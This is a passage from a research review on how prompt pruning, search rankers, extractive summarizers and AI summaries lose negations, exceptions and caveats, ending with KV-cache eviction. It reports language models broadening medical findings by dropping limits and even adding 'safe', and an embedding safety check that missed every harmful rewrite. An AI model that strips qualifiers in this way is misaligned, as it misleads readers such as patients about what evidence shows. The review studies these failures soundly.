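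The training method is a likely explanation. Deleting "not" often changes the response, and the pruner gets no reward when the response changes. Predictability scoring does not check for such changes. But the prompts were mostly short and the cuts light, and the count does not cover "never", "except" or "unless".

Even a low rate of lost negations can leave a fair number of errors. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) cites earlier counts in which 23% to 30% of sentences in general English contained a negation. If a 1,000-sentence manual had 250 negated sentences, losing 4% of the negations would damage about 10 sentences.

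The search found no comparable count of surviving negations for Selective Context or the LLMLingua tools. One may exist, since *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* mentions an earlier comparison of six methods that looked at which words they omit.

### Stopword lists and exemptions for "not"

The simplest pruners delete every word on a fixed list, commonly the English stopword list in NLTK, a programming toolkit for processing language. That list includes "not", so software that applies it unchanged deletes every "not", even when the word is unpredictable or important.

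Two tests suggest that deleting stopwords is a poor way to shorten a prompt, even apart from its effect on negation. When Jiang and colleagues removed NLTK's stopwords from their maths prompt, they cut only 20% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. LLMLingua cut more than 80% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) removed stopwords from a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6.5 points across four small models. Removing only "a", "an" and "the" did less damage. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not say whether their stopword list included "not". If it did, a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" would have become nonsense, which could explain part of the fall.

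Their own explanation, which doesn't involve negation, is based on their finding that models store a surprising amount of information about the preceding text at articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points even when they asked GPT-4o to delete only words whose removal left the meaning unchanged. If they are right, deleting small words can harm a model's performance even when a human reader would not miss them.

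Exempting negations by rule is easy and sensible, and it sacrifices very little compression. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, built a pruner without a language model and took "not", "no" and "never" off its stopword list, because removing "not" would "change meaning catastrophically". The pruner, with stopword removal as its main step, still shortened prompts by almost 30%.

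However, a restriction can lose its meaning even when the word "not" remains. One of Chokshi's optional steps removes articles and auxiliary verbs, including "could" and "should". "Staff could not open the valve" describes a problem, and "Staff should not open the valve" is a prohibition, but both become "Staff not open valve".

A short list of words exempt from deletion also misses restrictions that use other words. Chokshi's most aggressive step keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives, numerals, question words and negations. Unless the list of negations includes "except", this step would turn "Refund orders except gift cards" into "Refund orders gift cards".

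## Do search rankers notice negation and exceptions?

The fast rankers that do most searching barely detect negation and exceptions, while slower ones that process the question and passage together do much better. But a ranker that misses "not" scores a warning and its reversal about equally, so this failure alone doesn't make warnings disappear first. Exceptions can also be lost when they are in a different passage from the rule, because the search may return only the rule.

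### Four ways to score a passage

The main types of ranker differ in how much of the question and passage they compare directly.

A bi-encoder ranks passages by similarity, as described earlier, and represents each passage as a single list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. It can compute these vectors before anyone asks a question.

A late-interaction model, such as ColBERT, keeps a separate vector for every token. It pairs each token in the question with the most similar token in the passage and adds up the similarities.

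A cross-encoder takes the question and one passage as a single text and outputs a relevance score. Each word can therefore affect how the model processes the others, but the model has to run again for every passage.

A listwise reranker is a language model that receives the question and several passages at once and puts the passages in order.

The last two are slow, so search systems often use them only to reorder a shortlist. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026), for example, rerankers reordered 100 passages chosen by BM25, a standard keyword formula. A reranker can't add a warning that the first search missed.

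### Why "safe" and "not safe" look alike

Bi-encoders commonly compare two vectors, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The vectors below are made up for illustration and have only three numbers each.

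| Passage | Valve | Berries | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is safe to open | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The valve is not safe to open | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| The berries are not safe to eat | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The two valve passages contradict each other, but their similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. The two warnings have a similarity of 1/101, or 0.01, because they are about different things. If the query "Is the valve safe to open?" gets the same vector as the first passage, the valve passages score 1.00 and 0.98, and a small difference elsewhere in their wording could reverse their order.

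Real embeddings can behave similarly, even though they have no number reserved for safety. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that added "very well". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an instruction to withhold a study drug scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it.

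If two passages have a similarity of c, their scores for any question can differ by at most √(2 − 2c). At a similarity of 0.98 the limit is 0.2, and most questions would produce a much smaller gap. That makes errors likely but not inevitable, since the right passage only has to score slightly higher. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that bi-encoders must get some of these cases wrong, but the proof's assumptions contradict each other because they require the same question to give two nearly identical vectors very different scores.

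Search rankers appear to miss negation partly because reversing an instruction often changes only one word, while paraphrasing it changes most of them. A score that responds to wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words with the original, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task, but it suggests that some embeddings carry information about negation. The encoder in the commercial system that Frias audited did no better than chance on the test as a whole.

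### NevIR and its successors

*NevIR*, the test with the nickel coins, contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ only by a negation. Paid workers wrote one question for each passage. Weller and colleagues barred them from using any word that appeared in only one passage of the pair, so that rankers couldn't succeed by matching words.

A ranker scores a point only if it puts the right passage first for both questions in a pair. Random ordering does this 25% of the time (½ × ½). A ranker that puts the same passage first both times gets one question right but scores nothing. A score below 25% therefore usually means that the ranker barely responded to the negation, not that it read negations backwards.

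van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The table compares the original results with the best score for each type in the later study.

| Type of ranker | Original test, 2023 | Best score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword and related methods | 2–9% | 10% |
| Bi-encoder | 7–11% | 39% |
| Late interaction | 13–20% | 20% |
| Cross-encoder | 22–51% | 65% |
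| Listwise language model | not tested | 77% |

The best bi-encoder was unusual. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 23%, slightly below chance. Among listwise rerankers, model size mattered a great deal, with a small Qwen model scoring 11% and OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 77%. Because o3-mini dates from early 2025, current models may well do better. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

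However, *NevIR* gives a reranker only two passages to compare, and longer lists can be much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to pick the most relevant of 100 passages, its ranking scored 0.52 on a common 0-to-1 scale in one web-search test, compared with 0.50 for BM25 alone. The same model scored 0.75 when it graded passages one by one. These tests weren't about negation, but they are a reason not to expect 77% when a reranker has to choose from a long list.

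Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested *NevIR* under conditions closer to real search. They put about 2,000 of its passages into one collection and searched it using both embeddings and keywords. The right passage had an average rank of 4.0, and its near-twin 4.2. The search got both questions right for only 11% of pairs, but it put both passages in the top 20 for 96% of questions.

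Rerankers then improved the order within that top 20. A cross-encoder raised the share of pairs with both questions right to 43%, and the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59%. Qwen3 graded each passage from 0 to 4, and in 27% of cases it gave the right passage and its near-twin the same grade. Most of these ties were at 4, the grade meant for passages that explicitly met every condition in the question.

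A system that passes on 20 passages would therefore usually give the model both the right passage and its opposite, while one that passes on only the top result would often give it the wrong one. The collection was small, though, and in a larger one both passages might rank too low to be included.

### When the question contains the restriction

*ExcluIR* tests restrictions in the question, whereas *NevIR* tests negation in the passages. One question, for example, asks for a film starring Paul Walker "other than" *Noel*. *ExcluIR* has 3,452 questions, each with one document that answers it and one about the excluded subject. A ranker that ignores the exclusion fails to follow a restriction that is still in the question, so no text has been lost.

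Random ranking would put the right document first in 50% of cases. BM25 did so in 53%, ColBERT in 56% to 60%, and the best cross-encoder in 71%. ColBERT's scoring method partly explains its result, because the name of the excluded film closely matches the same name in the unwanted document and raises that document's score, while "excluding" has nothing useful to match. Zhang and colleagues found that training on thousands of similar questions helped some models a lot. For example, SEAL, which finds documents by generating phrases from them, rose from 60% to 78%.

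Current embedding models still retrieve most of the material that a query excludes. In *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026), four embedding models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family ranked the right document in the top five for about 94% of *ExcluIR* questions, but they also ranked the excluded document in the top five for 73% to 89%.

Kim and colleagues propose a simple correction. A language model first picks out what the user wants to avoid, and the software then penalizes documents about it:

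new score = similarity to the question − β × similarity to the excluded subject

With β at 0.3, OpenAI's larger embedding model put excluded documents in the top five 54% of the time, down from 89%, and found almost as many of the right documents as before. Setting β to 1 removed nearly all the excluded documents but also lost a noticeable share of the right ones, some of which mentioned the excluded subject in passing.

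### The cost of training on negation

Training a ranker on *NevIR*'s own examples raises its *NevIR* score but can damage ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised one bi-encoder's *NevIR* score from 11% to 50%, but after the training it scored only 0.06 on ordinary search. That score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so a ranker that always put a relevant result first would score 1. In a similar run in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025), the same model's ordinary search score fell from 0.35 after the first round of training to 0.06 after the twentieth.

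Stopping training at a better point avoids some of this damage. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the version that did best on negation and ordinary search together, the bi-encoder still scored 49% on *NevIR* and 0.20 on ordinary search. This choice did not lower a cross-encoder's *NevIR* score. A listwise reranker did not get worse at ordinary search, although the researchers could check this on only 87 questions.

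Bian and colleagues show that a negation score can hide damage to the overall ranking. They trained a small ranker only to put the right passage in each pair above the nearly identical wrong one. The trained ranker did this slightly more often than the original search, but the right passage's average rank fell from 4th to 92nd. Few systems would forward a passage ranked that low.

Training on *NevIR* did not help most types of ranker with *ExcluIR*, or vice versa. Only the cross-encoder improved on both. The other models may have learned patterns specific to one test instead of how negation works in general.

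### Some negations are harder than others

One reason for the poor transfer may be that the two tests contain different kinds of negation. Petcu and colleagues sort negations into five broad types:

- Sentential: separate words such as "not", "no" and "none".
- Exclusion: words such as "besides", which the researchers call exceptors, and conflicts between quantities, such as "all" and "some are not".
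- Affixal: parts of words, as in "unsafe" or "harmless".
- Implicit: words with a negative meaning, such as "refuse", "avoid" and "lack".
- Contrasting: opposites such as "slow" and "fast".

By one count, more than 81% of *ExcluIR* is exclusion. The negation in a sample of *NevIR* was mostly sentential, affixal or implicit, and 31 of the 225 sampled pairs appeared to contain no negation.

Petcu and colleagues then had a language model write new test pairs covering every type. Rankers found exceptors harder than the other types, which suggests they may struggle with rules like "refund any order except gift cards". But people got only about 66% of these pairs right, and the human checkers disagreed most about the exceptors, so some of the difficulty may come from badly written examples.

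Rankers may also miss changes in how strong a statement is, which matters for caveats and obligations. Frias audited a safety check that uses embeddings to detect when rewriting changes an instruction's meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes, and its weakest areas included changes from "must" to "should". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining encoders on examples written by a language model to improve their response to negation and hedging.

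### Indifference is not preference

A ranker loses warnings preferentially only if it ranks them lower than comparable passages without warnings. Ignoring "not" doesn't by itself cause this. If a manual contains only "The valve is not safe to open", a ranker that ignores "not" will find that sentence as easily as it would have found "The valve is safe to open".

When rankers put the same passage first for both questions, Weller and colleagues checked which passage it was. Bi-encoders favoured the passage with the negation about as often as the one without. When the better rankers were wrong, they mostly favoured the passage with the negation, which is the opposite of what the critics fear.

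For a much larger comparison in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one claim in each document, producing about 63,000 pairs. They then checked which version scored higher for a search on the general topic. A Qwen3 embedding model ranked the original first in 56% of the pairs it retrieved, and a Jina model did so in 52%. If only the higher-scoring document in each pair got through, the reversed version would be lost about 1.3 times as often as the original with Qwen3, and 1.1 times as often with Jina.

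BM25 ranked the original above the reversed version in 69% of pairs, which would be a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Abrishamchian and colleagues count this in BM25's favour because it can tell the two versions apart, but it is a disadvantage for a reader who needs the reversed claim. BM25 only counts words, so it probably favoured the originals because some edits removed words that matched the search or made the document longer.

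Even this is not evidence of a bias against restrictions, because many of the reversals add no restriction or negative word. For example, one edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". A fair test would compare warnings and permissions that are similar in length and share the same number of words with the question.

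*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) tests a more practical case, in medical research. One of its systems used embeddings to search for 25 negative rewordings of each claim, such as "no effect of". It found supporting evidence well but contradicting evidence poorly. This could look like a bias toward positive findings, but insensitivity to negation would also produce it, because adding "no" to a search hardly changes its vector, so the results stay much the same.

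Even a ranker that favors neither of two conflicting passages can be dangerous when only one gets through. Some software removes search results that look like duplicates, and a filter in the toolkit LangChain treats passages with a similarity of 0.95 or more as redundant. In tests by Frias, between 20% and 90% of the time, the filter dropped a document that disagreed with the one it kept. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't favor keeping a permission over a warning. But if the filter drops the warning, the reader gets the permission with nothing to contradict it.

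### When the exception is in another passage

Before ranking a long document, a search system has to split it into passages, or chunks. Suppose a company's policy says "Refund any order under $50" in section 4 and "Section 4 does not apply to gift cards" two pages later. An employee asks whether to refund a $30 order. The first chunk matches the question well, but the second doesn't mention refunds, orders or dollars. Even a ranker that handles negation perfectly could return the rule without the exception.

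Legal texts often separate a rule from the text that limits it. *CRAwLeR* (2026) splits a Polish statute at its line breaks. One paragraph gives the head of a fire service unit authority over firefighters on assignment to civilian institutions. The next preserves the powers of the head of the civilian institution, but it refers only to "paragraph 1", so a reader who sees it as a separate chunk can tell little about what it limits. *StrucChunk* (2026) describes the same problem with phrases such as "subject to Section 167", which ordinary chunking separates from the section they refer to.

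Better chunking helps when a rule and its exception are close together. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) found that searches of Germany's civil code worked best with chunks that followed the law's sections and subsections. Fixed-size chunks routinely separated conditions from their consequences, and overlapping the chunks reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Keeping sections whole doesn't help when the exception is in a different section. The software would then have to follow cross-references, which the study leaves to future work.

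Search rankers could miss exceptions more often than rules, because an exception can refer to its rule without repeating the rule's words, whereas the rule usually names its subject. The cause would be the missing words, not the negation, so "Section 4 also applies to gift cards" would be just as hard to find as "Section 4 does not apply to gift cards". Comparing how often a search misses each kind of sentence would show whether being an exception makes a sentence harder to find.

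A brief search found no measurements of how often systems retrieve a rule without its exception in law, medicine or company policy. *StrucChunk* cites earlier findings that commercial legal tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, and that failed retrieval caused roughly 40% to 50% of those errors. These figures cover every kind of retrieval failure and don't count missing exceptions separately.

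## What extracted and AI-written summaries leave out

Summaries that copy sentences can drop the heading that made those sentences prohibitions, while AI-written summaries are more likely to drop the qualifiers that limit a claim. In a 2025 test on medical abstracts, some models broadened limited conclusions far more often than they narrowed broad ones. This is stronger evidence that shortening removes caveats disproportionately than the studies of pruners and rankers provide. But information about threats seems to survive retelling well, so a warning that describes a danger may be more likely to survive than a bare prohibition.

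### Choosing sentences by word counts

In 1958, IBM researcher Hans Peter Luhn described a program that scored each sentence in an article by how often its words appeared in the article, then printed the highest-scoring sentences as an abstract. The reasoning, as Orăşan (2007) explains in *The Role of Linguistic Information for Shallow Language Processing*, is that writers repeat the words for their main topics.

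In the simplest version, a word's score is the number of times it appears in the text, and a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores. The software ignores stopwords, which would otherwise dominate the scores. Having "not" on the stopword list matters less here than in prompt pruning, because the extractor keeps or drops whole sentences.

Suppose an extractor scores each sentence by adding up how often its words appear in the document, ignoring common words such as "do", "not", "the" and "to". If a pump manual uses "pressure" 25 times, "valve" 20 times, "open" 10 times and "release" 5 times, then "Open the valve to release pressure" and "Do not open the valve to release pressure" both score 60. The extractor is therefore as likely to choose a prohibition about the manual's main subject as the matching instruction. "Never wear loose sleeves" might score only 4, because the manual hardly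 mentions clothing. The extractor would drop it, but it would also drop an equally isolated fact, such as the colour of the casing.

A common refinement gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents:

score of a word = (times it appears in this text) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. This formula gives "not" almost no weight, even without a stopword list. If 990 of 1,000 documents contain "not" and it appears 20 times in one of them, its score for that document is 0.2, using natural logarithms. A technical term that appears 20 times in the same document but is found in only 10 of the 1,000 scores 92.

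Ranking sentences by total score favours long ones, which puts short warnings at a disadvantage. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki describe a variant of Luhn's method that avoids this by dividing a segment's total score by its number of words.

The usual tests of these extractors would not reveal a lost negation. Orăşan compared extracts from 65 research articles with the authors' abstracts by removing stopwords and then measuring how similar the word counts were. If his stopword list included "not", an extract saying that a method worked could match an abstract saying that it did not.

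### Counting "perhaps" against a sentence

*New Methods in Automatic Extracting* (Edmundson, 1969) added three clues to word frequency: a sentence's location, the words it shared with the title and headings, and whether it contained certain "cue words". Extractors of this kind scored a sentence higher for cue words such as "important" and "definitely" and lower for ones such as "unclear" and "perhaps".

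Penalizing "perhaps" amounts to an explicit rule against caveats. "The drug is perhaps safe for children" would score lower than "The drug is safe for children", so an extractor choosing between them would pick the more confident claim. The designers probably wanted to skip tentative remarks and minor details rather than restrictions, since "for example" also lowered a sentence's score.

It is less clear that the method lowered the scores of sentences with negative words. The University of Helsinki slides list "impossible" and "hardly" among Edmundson's cue words, next to "significant", but don't show whether each word raised or lowered a sentence's score. "Impossible" could easily have raised it, since a proof that something is impossible is often a paper's main result.

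### A correct quotation with the opposite meaning

An extractor that copies an instruction word for word can still reverse its meaning by leaving out the heading above it. For example, a safety page might list some actions under "Do" and others under "Don't". If the software drops both headings, both lists read as advice, so only the prohibitions change meaning.

Google's answer about seizures failed in a similar way. In October 2021, a Twitter user posted the answer next to the web page it came from. According to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, Google told people to hold down the person having the seizure, put something in their mouth, give CPR during the seizure, and offer food or water before the person was alert. The page listed all four as things not to do.

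The answer included the page's remark that putting something in the mouth could injure the teeth or jaw, but left out the instruction not to do so.

PhoneArena quotes the page with "DO NOT" before every item, although it may have repeated a single heading. It also reports that the technology site The Verge confirmed the error, and that by late December the same question no longer produced the answer.

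In 2022 Google announced that it would check these answers against other highly ranked pages. Google's search vice president, Pandu Nayak, acknowledged that this check would not have prevented the seizure error and said the remedy was to "appropriately extract enough of the context" (Robertson, 2022, *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*). His explanation suggests that the software cut the page in the wrong place, whereas Weller and colleagues blamed a failure to understand negation. Both may be right, since software that doesn't understand negation may be more likely to cut the "do not".

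### What Google's first-aid answers left out

In *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) counted how often extraction lost prohibitions. In the winter of 2022–23, they asked Google what to do about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and a person who wasn't breathing. They collected 27 different answers that Google had extracted from web pages, then checked both the answers and the pages against a list of instructions from the Red Cross's international guidelines.

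Six of the answers were about seizures. The table shows how many of the six source pages, and how many of Google's six answers, gave each instruction in full. It leaves out three instructions that none of the pages gave in full.

| Instruction | Source pages | Google's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services if needed | 6 | 0 |
| Do not force anything between the teeth | 5 | 1 |
| Loosen clothing around the neck | 5 | 3 |
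| Put soft padding under the head | 4 | 4 |
| Do not restrain the person | 3 | 1 |
| Move dangerous objects away | 3 | 2 |
| Lay the person down | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid moving the person unless in danger | 2 | 0 |
| Remove eyeglasses | 2 | 1 |

The pages contained the three prohibitions 10 times, and Google's answers contained them twice, a loss of 80%. Mentions of the six requirements fell from 22 to 12, a loss of 45%. The answers lost prohibitions at about 1.8 times the rate of requirements.

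This fits the critics' worry, but six answers is a very small sample, and nobody matched the instructions for length or position. The worst loss was also a requirement. Across all five emergencies, 23 source pages told readers to call emergency services, but only 3 answers did. Excluding that instruction, the seizure answers kept 12 of 16 requirements, so the result depends heavily on which requirements are counted.

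Birkun and Gautam think that Google copied the passage that most resembled the question and could not select the important instructions from the whole page. If so, an instruction's chance of being included depended on where it appeared on the page. Pages may often put advice on padding, clothing and nearby objects in one list, the prohibitions in another, and the emergency number at the end.

One of the three chest pain answers at least partly covered the advice to consider chewing aspirin, but none mentioned the people who shouldn't take it, such as those with an allergy or a bleeding disorder. Extraction only partly explains the omission, because just one of the three source pages mentioned these people, and it did so incompletely.

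### How AI summaries broaden scientific claims

Language models write new sentences, so they can state a finding but leave out its limits. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full-length medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

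Four of the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

Two experts checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **Generic claims** describe a whole category without saying how many or which members the finding covers. One abstract reported that aspirin led to more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin within 90 days, among patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after these operations, without mentioning the 90 days or the osteoarthritis.
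- **Present-tense claims** turn the result of one study into a standing fact. An abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- **Recommendations** tell people what to do. Where one abstract described its results as supporting a Mediterranean diet for certain patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

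The coffee summary kept the word "not", so a count of surviving negations would have missed the change. A summary of a diabetes trial left out more. The abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, "without an effect on BMI". LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That sentence omitted the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on BMI, and it added the word "safe".

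Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for the summaries as for the original abstracts. The odds are the number of texts with such a conclusion divided by the number without one. For two of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the odds were 9 and 39 times as high.

### Broadening compared with narrowing

A careless summarizer could also make the opposite mistake and turn a broad conclusion into a limited one, so comparing how often each mistake occurs is a reasonable test of bias. Peters and Chin-Yee report that broadening was far more common. However, 80 of the 100 medical abstracts had only limited conclusions and 20 had a broad one, so the comparison needs to be adjusted for there being four times as many opportunities to broaden as to narrow.

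The table makes this adjustment for the newer models, when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Limited conclusions broadened (of 80) | Broad conclusions narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

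LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions about nine times as often as it narrowed them, relative to the number it could have broadened or narrowed, and ChatGPT-4o did so four times as often. For ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two rates were similar. There were only 20 broad conclusions to narrow, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but those for LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o are too large for that.

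This is good evidence that some models drop limits more often than other content. Where the limits appear in the text probably doesn't explain this, because a limit such as "within 90 days" is usually in the same sentence as the finding it qualifies. The model evidently used that sentence but left out the limit.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude models did not share the problem of overgeneralizing, since none differed significantly from the original abstracts. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its summaries contained a broad conclusion for 40 of the 100 medical abstracts, double the number in the originals. ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count as overgeneralizing, had almost the same number, 41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 31, is a more plausible exception.

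They also found that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA's count rose from 51 for version 2 to 89 for version 3.3, and Claude's rose from 19 for version 2 to 40 for 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's counts showed no steady trend, with 50 for GPT-4 Turbo, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

Some of the changes are minor. A summary counts as broadening if it says that surgery "is associated" with less cancer when the abstract said that it "was associated" with less, though few readers would object. Many of the summaries also hedged their broad claims with words like "suggests" or "may". The researchers judged only whether each broader claim went beyond the original text, not whether it was true. That is a fair standard for a summary, but it makes the counts a measure of unfaithfulness more than of harm.

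### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to "introduce any inaccuracies". Compared with the plain request, this prompt roughly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds can double without the number of such summaries doubling. With ChatGPT-4o, the number rose from 65 to 80 out of 100, which raised the odds from 1.9 (65/35) to 4 (80/20).

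The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A third prompt, which told the models to work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may behave like people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to. They describe this as untested. Another possible explanation is length. A summary counted as broad if it contained even one broad claim, and the statistical analysis did not adjust for the number of words. If asking for accuracy produced longer summaries, they would have had more room for such a claim.

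Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was a more reliable remedy. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

### People summarized the same articles more carefully

Writers can shorten a text without dropping the limits on its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of the 100 full-length medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The AI summaries, from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, had 4.85 times the odds of containing broad conclusions that the experts' summaries had.

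The comparison holds the models to a high standard, because these experts were writing for other specialists. A university press office, which has a reason to make research sound exciting, might have done no better than the models. The comparison also leaves out Claude, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

The cause may be training rather than any judgement about which words matter. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their responses, and the researchers suggest that raters prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable. A model trained this way would learn to leave out qualifiers even when it had room for them. Chen and Salle and colleagues give a different explanation for agents' summaries of their own work, which is that rules disappear because the agent can carry on without them.

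Newer models may also favor general claims more than people do. *Generics in science communication*, a follow-up from February 2026, asked laypeople, scientists and models, including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific conclusions. The models rated generic claims higher than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, while the people clearly did not. The study offers this as a possible reason for overgeneralized summaries, but it did not test summaries again, so it can't show whether models released since 2025 still broaden claims as much.

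The models' higher ratings are not necessarily mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1's justifications for its ratings often cited related findings or a scientific consensus. Other research may strongly support a general claim even when the abstract given to the model reports only one trial. But someone who asked for a summary of that trial would still get the wrong idea of what it found.

### Bad news survives retelling

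Experiments on retelling seem to suggest the opposite. In these experiments, called transmission chains, one person reads a text and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Negative and threatening details tend to survive more retellings than other details. In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran similar chains with ChatGPT in place of people and found that it also favoured negative and threatening content.

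This is evidence against the idea that summaries discard everything cautionary. But negative content is about something bad, whereas negation is a way of denying or forbidding something, and either can occur without the other:

| Statement | Describes something bad | Contains a negation |
|---|---|---|
| The drug can cause liver failure. | Yes | No |
| The drug does not affect the liver. | No | Yes |
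| Do not take the drug with milk. | No | Yes |
| Do not take the drug with alcohol, which can cause liver failure. | Yes | Yes |

A preference for threatening content should help preserve the first and last statements, but it does not protect the second or third. The third is the kind of bare prohibition that often appears in an agent's instructions.

The same preference could even make some negations more likely to disappear. If a report finds no evidence that a vaccine causes seizures, the seizures are the memorable part. A retelling that keeps the seizures but drops "no evidence" is wrong and more alarming than the original.

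One of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee quote fits this pattern. The original abstract reported that climate disinformation had strong harmful effects and that there was "almost no evidence" that attempts to protect people against it worked. In its sentence on the main findings, ChatGPT-4 described the harm in detail but left out the finding about protection. This is only one example, and the rest of the summary may have mentioned that finding.

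In the seizure answer, Google similarly kept the risk of a broken tooth but dropped the "do not". A fairer test would put the same prohibition into a text with and without its reason, and count how often summaries keep each version. If the reason helps, "Never restart the database during the day, because it can corrupt open orders" should be kept more often than "Never restart the database during the day". To count, a summary would have to include the "never" as well as the risk to open orders.

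## Cache eviction: does wording or position decide which instructions go?

In the tests so far, position has mostly decided which instructions are lost. Chen, Geh and colleagues compared five eviction policies, and three of them kept more of whichever instruction came last, whether or not it was a prohibition. Only one policy seemed to respond to wording, and it kept more of the prohibition. Refusals, which models learn in training, can outlast the written safety instructions, but they can also weaken while the model still understands the request.

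### What eviction removes

For each token, the KV cache stores the key and value described earlier. Each layer of the model also computes a third list of numbers, called a query. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, which gives each token an attention weight:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kᵢ is token i's key, and d is the length of each list. The weights add up to 1. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. The cache doesn't store old queries, because later tokens don't need them.

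Eviction deletes some of the cached keys and values. The attention weights on the rest must still add up to 1, so they all grow. Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* that the usual methods don't correct for this distortion.

Eviction differs from deleting words from a prompt because the software often evicts entries only after the model has read the whole prompt. Above the first layer, a token's key and value depend partly on the tokens it attended to in the layer below. In "Never quote prices", the entry for "prices" may therefore still hold some information about "never" after the entry for "never" has gone. Each layer also has its own cache, so a policy can evict a word from one layer and keep it in another. Counting an instruction's surviving entries therefore gives only a rough idea of how much of its meaning survives.

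### Three ways to choose

StreamingLLM evicts tokens by position alone. It keeps the first few tokens, typically four, and the most recent ones, and evicts everything in between. It keeps the first tokens because models give them a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, an effect known as the attention sink.

H2O, short for "heavy-hitter oracle", divides the cache between recent tokens and "heavy hitters", the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. According to *SelKV* (2026), it normally chooses again which tokens to keep every time the model generates a token.

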